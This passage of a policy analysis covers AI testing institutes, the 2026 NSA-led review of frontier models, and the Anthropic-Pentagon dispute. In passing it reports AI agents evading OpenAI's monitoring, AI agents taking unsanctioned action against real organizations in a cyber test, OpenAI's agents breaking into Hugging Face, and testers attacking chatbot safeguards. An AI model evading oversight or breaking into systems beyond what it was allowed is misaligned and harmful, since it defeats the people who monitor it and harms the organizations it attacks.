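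The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. Members of the public cannot switch off these safeguards, so a published comparison with a Chinese model still depended on private cooperation from American companies.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, which it would run with the Home Office. Reich thought at the time that the change was mostly branding.

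He was largely right about the research. The institute still studies alignment, the control of models that might be misaligned, and whether models can evade oversight or copy themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". The change of name therefore did the AI safety community little harm, even though it removed the community's own word, "safety". Bias, the subject ministers ruled out, mattered more to AI ethics researchers than to the AI safety community. The institute still studies how AI might influence people's views, however.

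The institute's daily work also looks much the same. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to attack its safeguards.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censoring and regulating innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government (NIST, 2025). It would also continue testing, and FedScoop judged its main role "more or less the same".

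NIST did not remove "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium, which had about 280 member organizations in 2024, now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). But some of the older research has continued, and the centre is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about how to measure uplift.

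Reich had hoped that a narrow focus on national security would protect the American institute after the change of president, because the Trump administration had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The testing survived, but once officials regarded the results as security information, they had a reason to bring the testers closer to the White House and keep the results from the public.

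### CAISI in 2026

CAISI gained more access to models in the spring of 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be classified. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

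Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to CyberScoop. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

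On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency and other bodies a classified process for testing frontier models. A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Ramkumar's unnamed sources said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office cites Ramkumar's article as its source.

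Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing. In his letter, he gave competition with China as a main reason (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI had found security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he wanted American businesses to know about them.

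CAISI continued to publish some of its work. NIST (2026) dates its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, to 17 July, and the Kimi K3 report followed six days later. NIST also lists an August post on GLM-5.3. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, therefore overstates the pause in reporting that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The pause seems not to have covered general guidance on testing or reports on Chinese models, whose publication serves American companies.

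Control over CAISI has moved towards the White House. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

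Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at $15 million and estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

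Outsiders have little chance of settling the argument about independence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the cyber director's office declined to release key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### Are the institutes boundary organizations?

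David Guston's three criteria are that an organization helps people create and use boundary objects, involves both scientists and officials, and answers to both sides. Both institutes easily meet the first criterion, with evaluations as the boundary object. A company can use a result from the Kimi K3 tests to argue that American models lead the field, while a cyber agency can read the same result as a warning about what attackers may soon be able to do. Budd saw such results as a reason for businesses to avoid Chinese models. They can all use the results without agreeing about whether AI might one day escape human control.

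The institutes also meet the second criterion, since both have employed safety researchers alongside career officials. The American one has become less balanced. In 2024 its director came from the White House and its head of AI safety from the research community. In 2026 White House officials oversaw it, including Cairncross, a former chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Politico report of concerns that he lacked technical skills.

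Both institutes have more trouble with accountability. The British institute answers to a minister, and no scientific body can discipline it or replace its leaders. It partly compensates by exposing its work to criticism. It releases many of its testing tools publicly, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. That test made other governments want to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute has also published a report on its own failure, in which AI agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

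CAISI once had similar ties to the research community through its published methods and its consortium. Since June 2026, outside scientists have had fewer results to check, while the White House's control has grown. CAISI now looks more like an ordinary government office with technical staff than a boundary organization. Both institutes also depend on AI companies, a third party that Guston's criteria leave out, because the companies decide whether there is an unreleased model to test.

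### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators access that neither company had publicly offered to a government institute. The best known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that began as the evaluations team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

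OpenAI gave access to a wider group of evaluators. In mid-November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works on subjects agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may find it hard to do so if it wants to keep its access.

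METR has already published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. In October it reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, ran the test and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

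Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar daily access but less authority. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and if Anthropic ignores a danger, METR can at most publish a redacted version of its findings.

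## Frontier model testing moves to the National Security Agency in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and it withheld the model from the public. This result, from the company's own work, changed American AI policy more than any other test result that year. President Trump had moved to free AI from government constraints on his first day in office. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main say over which models the government should examine before release. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks.

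### Why Mythos persuaded the White House

Banks, utilities and hospitals could use a model like Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Attackers could use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains. Officials already knew of the danger, as they had with biological weapons, but claims about software are much easier to check. An engineer can usually confirm a reported flaw by trying to exploit it, whereas the biological claim had needed a long laboratory trial with an uncertain result. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos in April and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, so the White House did not have to rely on Anthropic alone.

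Think tanks seem to have mattered less here than in the chip controls. Saif Khan of CSET published his plan 21 months before the 2022 rule and then joined the White House. The Brennan Center, the Center for American Progress and the Federation of American Scientists published their analyses of the 2026 order after Trump had signed it, mostly to criticize it. In 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND had already asked the Senate for independent assessments of new models, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had been examining unreleased models since 2024. Anthropic's announcement, rather than these earlier ideas, explains why the White House acted in the spring of 2026.

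Anthropic's influence on the order is therefore *probable*, since several analysts name Mythos as a cause, though the order does not mention it. The think tanks' influence is only *possible*. The AI safety community may have had more effect through Anthropic, whose practice of testing models for dangerous abilities and holding some of them back came partly from that community. Anthropic may have changed the timing more than the outcome, however. By late June officials were also worried about a new OpenAI model, so they would probably have faced the same question that summer anyway.

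### Ninety days or thirty

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center reports that Trump declined to sign it in May because he thought it would stifle innovation. According to press reports, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI czar in March, persuaded Trump to hold off. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the review period to 30 days.

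He *probably* influenced that number. The sequence of events fits, but the account rests on press reports, and Trump had long disliked AI regulation without any prompting. If the reports are right, a private citizen with access to the president changed the order more visibly than any think tank did.

The difference mattered because companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic had new versions of Mythos in June, September and November, so a 90-day review could have lasted about as long as the gap between versions. Thirty days is easier for developers but leaves testers little time to run the tests, settle any disagreement with the company about how serious a flaw is, and agree on a remedy, which then takes time to reach users.

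Responsibility for testing also shifted that spring. When CAISI announced agreements with three more companies on 5 May, the White House was still considering orders to create an AI working group and to stop companies interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The order signed four weeks later directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design the new tests. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, kept only a consulting role.

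### How the process works

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with roughly six steps:

1. The three agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
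3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.
6. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

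The 30 days therefore come before the release to selected partners, which may come well before a public release. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

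The new process differs from Biden's in almost every respect:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| Models covered | Published amounts of training computation | Classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| Who tests | The developer | The government |
| Subjects of the tests | Biology, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | Cyber operations |
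| Power to stop a release | None | None |

A threshold based on ability avoids the main weakness of counting computation, which misses efficient models such as DeepSeek's. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to design a model that falls just below the threshold, as Nvidia designed its A800 chip to fall just below export limits. But a developer could work out for itself whether it had passed 10^26 operations, whereas it has to ask the government whether it has passed a classified threshold. Outside researchers cannot check the answer. The order also covers a narrower range of dangers. It does not call for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades human control, and the Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security.

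The NSA has the lead partly because its partners are less equipped for it. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The Treasury knows bank security but has little experience with AI risks in general. The NSA had avoided the deepest cuts, though it lost some of its leaders in a political purge in 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous on the second point, because developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out their model's status, but the director is the only official it names as making a determination. If the tests were flawed, for example because the answers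 were in a model's training data, nobody outside the process would be able to notice.

The agency may also want to use the models it tests, since a model that finds flaws in other people's software would help it spy on foreign networks. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June meant to speed up military and intelligence use of advanced AI while protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation. The memorandum tells the security agencies to work with companies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals".

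The memorandum is closer to think-tank research than the order is, in that it tells security agencies, including the NSA, to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology, possibly through joint testing and technical support. RAND researchers had concluded in 2024 that companies could not protect their models from the most capable states without such help. RAND's influence here is only *possible*, because any counterintelligence official could have reached the same conclusion.

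### The Commerce Department acts first

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, before the new tests existed, the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew them from public use altogether, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality.

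*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the department referred to technologies essential to national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently alerted officials to the problem. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic had played a part, but the administration's allies denied this. By November Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to everyone.

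The same bureau had written the 2022 chip controls and the January 2025 diffusion framework, both of which set published thresholds. The June directive applied to one company's products and took effect without a published threshold.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The administration cleared the models for a broad launch by 8 July.

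### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework under which companies would submit their models. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

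Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but one source said it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies then review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company's employees have only limited use of it.

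The last provision relates to safety researchers' concern about what companies do with powerful models before releasing them. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, partly by using an unreleased model. But the June order had already called for protection against "insider risk", so officials may have been thinking mainly of theft.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The American government's main worry about foreign AI is the open models of Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have no reason to seek its approval. American developers of open models were unsure whether the omission would spare them some trouble or push customers towards closed models that the government appears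 to have approved.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters particularly to Britain, because its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to unreleased models.

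### Is it licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and penalizes those that act without it. The June order explicitly bars reading its testing provisions as authority for such a system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the order could not lawfully have created one because it invokes no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly block the attempt.

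Adam Conner argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system and that the programme is voluntary "in name only". His paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that the government decides which models need review, influences who gets them early, and has shown that it can remove a model from the market. OpenAI saw what had happened to Anthropic and delayed its own launch two weeks later.

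The legal objection does not fully answer his argument, because the pressure on companies came from outside the order. The Commerce Department acted under its existing power to control exports of sensitive technology. A company can lawfully decline to submit a model under the framework, but it must consider whether the department might then restrict that model.

People with quite different politics have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes it as arbitrary licensing after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

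The description fits the events of June and early July well. It is harder to apply to what followed, because two cases do not show how the government would treat a company that refused to take part under the finished framework. Ordinary licensing would also give companies protections that this arrangement lacks, since applicants can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and challenge a refusal in court. Conner points out that under secret rules a president could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a competitor of a favoured company. He does not claim that either has happened.

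Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models instead of "the national security apparatus". Both proposals would give the government more formal authority than the June order does, and give the public more control over how officials use it.

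### Independent assessors

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but have third-party assessors check them. The Defense Department would appoint the assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which private or academic organizations run for the government. The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organization does.

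This would probably catch some technical errors without taking much longer. It would add less independence from the government, because the centres rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and an assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that a test is wrong. The published criteria for trusted partners would be a firmer check if the government also published the list of companies that got early access, because anyone could then compare the two.

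### An accord and a task force

The White House added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

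Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October it had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This gave the companies a second group of officials to deal with, again led partly from the intelligence agencies.

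### Telling the government first

A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December shows how directly the leading companies and the security agencies now deal with each other. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

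*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the public received partial and confusing information. On Monday Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and urged an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

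The companies' findings influenced the NSA's call, and both the agency and the companies have acknowledged the connection. The government already wanted organizations to adopt the new standards, so the findings affected the speed of the change more than its direction. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Reporting a weakness privately before announcing it is normal practice in computer security because it gives defenders time to act. It also leaves the public dependent on the people who know about the weakness. The companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before the NSA spoke publicly.

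## The Trump administration's rejection of the AI safety network in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to protect military computer systems from sabotage. Hegseth blamed "effective altruism". Anthropic sued the government in March, and the lawsuit was still under way when the company shared its cryptography findings with the government. In September, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, other officials made the same attack. Federal agencies nevertheless kept testing frontier models, and the campaign has so far hurt the network's standing more than the security policies the network had argued for.

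### Two limits on the use of Claude

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms always barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

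In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet operate them reliably and mistakes could be grave. Officials later ridiculed the fear of AI escaping human control, but neither of his arguments depended on it.

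Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials needing an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company in real time. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

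In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the department's case more carefully than the department did. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought that letting the supplier of a critical system keep control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. This concern is serious because a commander can't pause an operation to settle a contract dispute.

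Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy, while the second implied that the government needed it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. When the appeals court in Washington heard arguments in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that did not trust a supplier could simply stop buying from it.

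On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the company had been punished for criticizing the government. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that officials would write this to a company they expected to commit sabotage.

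The appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion | Manipulating a product, even with good intentions |
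| Why the department acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about the department's motive, which matters to any expert who both works for the government and criticizes it. Under the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic can campaign freely for AI regulation, but the department can still call the company a security risk because it shapes Claude's behaviour through training and refuses to permit every lawful use. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Brennan Center thinks the dispute has already shown other companies what can happen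 if they refuse.

Anthropic's supporters came from well outside AI safety. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's plan for chip controls, joined another brief. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticized the appeals ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors.

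On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

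### From warnings to a "hoax"

On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this took nine hours and that the labs "rarely agree on anything". Amodei published an essay arguing for a slowdown because AI was increasingly able to build more AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked the government to help with international coordination.

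Trump responded on Monday by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He said that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) noted that Trump put AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Trump had always favoured fast development, but in Basu's view he now saw the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit.

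The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner (2026), *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included groups linked to effective altruism and former Biden officials.

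Effective altruism was an easy target for a Republican administration. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left. Most were also young, white, male and highly educated.

### An unelected movement?

Much of the campaign was abuse, but it also contained a serious argument that people whom voters did not choose and cannot dismiss had influenced security policy. The network's history supplies some of the evidence. A few donors paid for think tanks and fellowships. People from those organizations took White House posts, helped write the chip controls and reportedly drafted parts of Biden's executive order. Others joined companies that sell AI to the military. Hegseth had made this argument in February, when he wrote that the president and the American people would decide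 the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

According to this argument, the country suffers if American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, but voters cannot hold the experts who recommended caution accountable. The September statements made the argument easier to believe because heads of AI companies now said openly that a slower pace would be worth the competitive disadvantage.

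Defenders of the network can reply that presidents and their appointees made the decisions. Biden's White House weakened or dropped most of what RAND's witness had proposed to the Senate. This argument is stronger against the charge that experts controlled policy than against the charge that they influenced it, since some of the advisers and officials had recently been colleagues.

The officials' claim about China is harder to defend. The network's best-documented achievement was helping to bring about the 2022 ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, but Trump later approved sales of H200 chips to Chinese customers. Officials were also selective in objecting to unelected influence. Sacks held no White House post when he reportedly got the June order's review period shortened. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, took a call from Trump on stage in September, and they agreed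 there was too much alarm about AI.

A conspiracy by outsiders also does not explain why the companies themselves warned of the danger. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. These leaders may believe the danger is real, or they may expect rules to hurt smaller competitors more, as some critics of licensing suspect. The "effective altruist" label is also loose. Scribner notes that people with ties to effective altruism were common among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

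The officials' best point is about accountability, but attacking a movement doesn't reveal who pays an adviser or who drafted a rule. The administration was also keeping its own framework for testing AI models secret at the time.

### Why the testing continued

While the administration was fighting Anthropic in court, it was working with the company. On 17 April, seven weeks after the ban, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model around then, according to news reports cited by Lin. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing frontier models. Even in his September posts about a hoax, he claimed his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

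These policies make more sense as part of a dispute over who controls the models. An administration protective of its authority has reason to refuse Anthropic's contract terms, which let a company limit what the government did, and to want testing, which lets the government examine what companies are building. Officials could also accept the tests without accepting the network's theory, since they can verify a software flaw but can't yet verify a prediction that some future system will escape human control.

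An idea can therefore stay in policy after officials reject the people who introduced it, if an agency has its own use for it. The surviving version may be narrower, as in the June order, which left out evasion of human control. This qualifies Haas's claim that experts gain influence through recognised authority. Authority seems to matter most for claims that officials cannot check for themselves, and those claims lost the most influence in 2026. Unlike Haas's ozone chemists, Anthropic owned the technology the government wanted to examine, so officials had to deal with the company whatever they thought of its philosophy.

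The NSA's tests may owe little to the network, since any government would probably want to examine a model like Mythos. The network's ideas *probably* survived at CAISI, where Paul Christiano and his colleagues had shaped the early tests, but it is only *possible* that they survived at the NSA. Nine months is also a short time in which to judge whether they will last. The White House has already removed one former Anthropic researcher from CAISI, and an agency that cannot hire from the small field of AI safety may struggle to keep its tests up to date. Rivalry with China, which Kalish blamed for limiting the network's influence, gave Trump an argument against the network, but it also gave security agencies another reason to keep testing.

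### Public opinion and the midterms

The campaign does not seem to have persuaded most Americans. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that opposition to AI grew after the campaign began. A single poll can't show that the campaign caused such a change, especially since company leaders had issued their own warnings days before it started and the July attack was still in the news.

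Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

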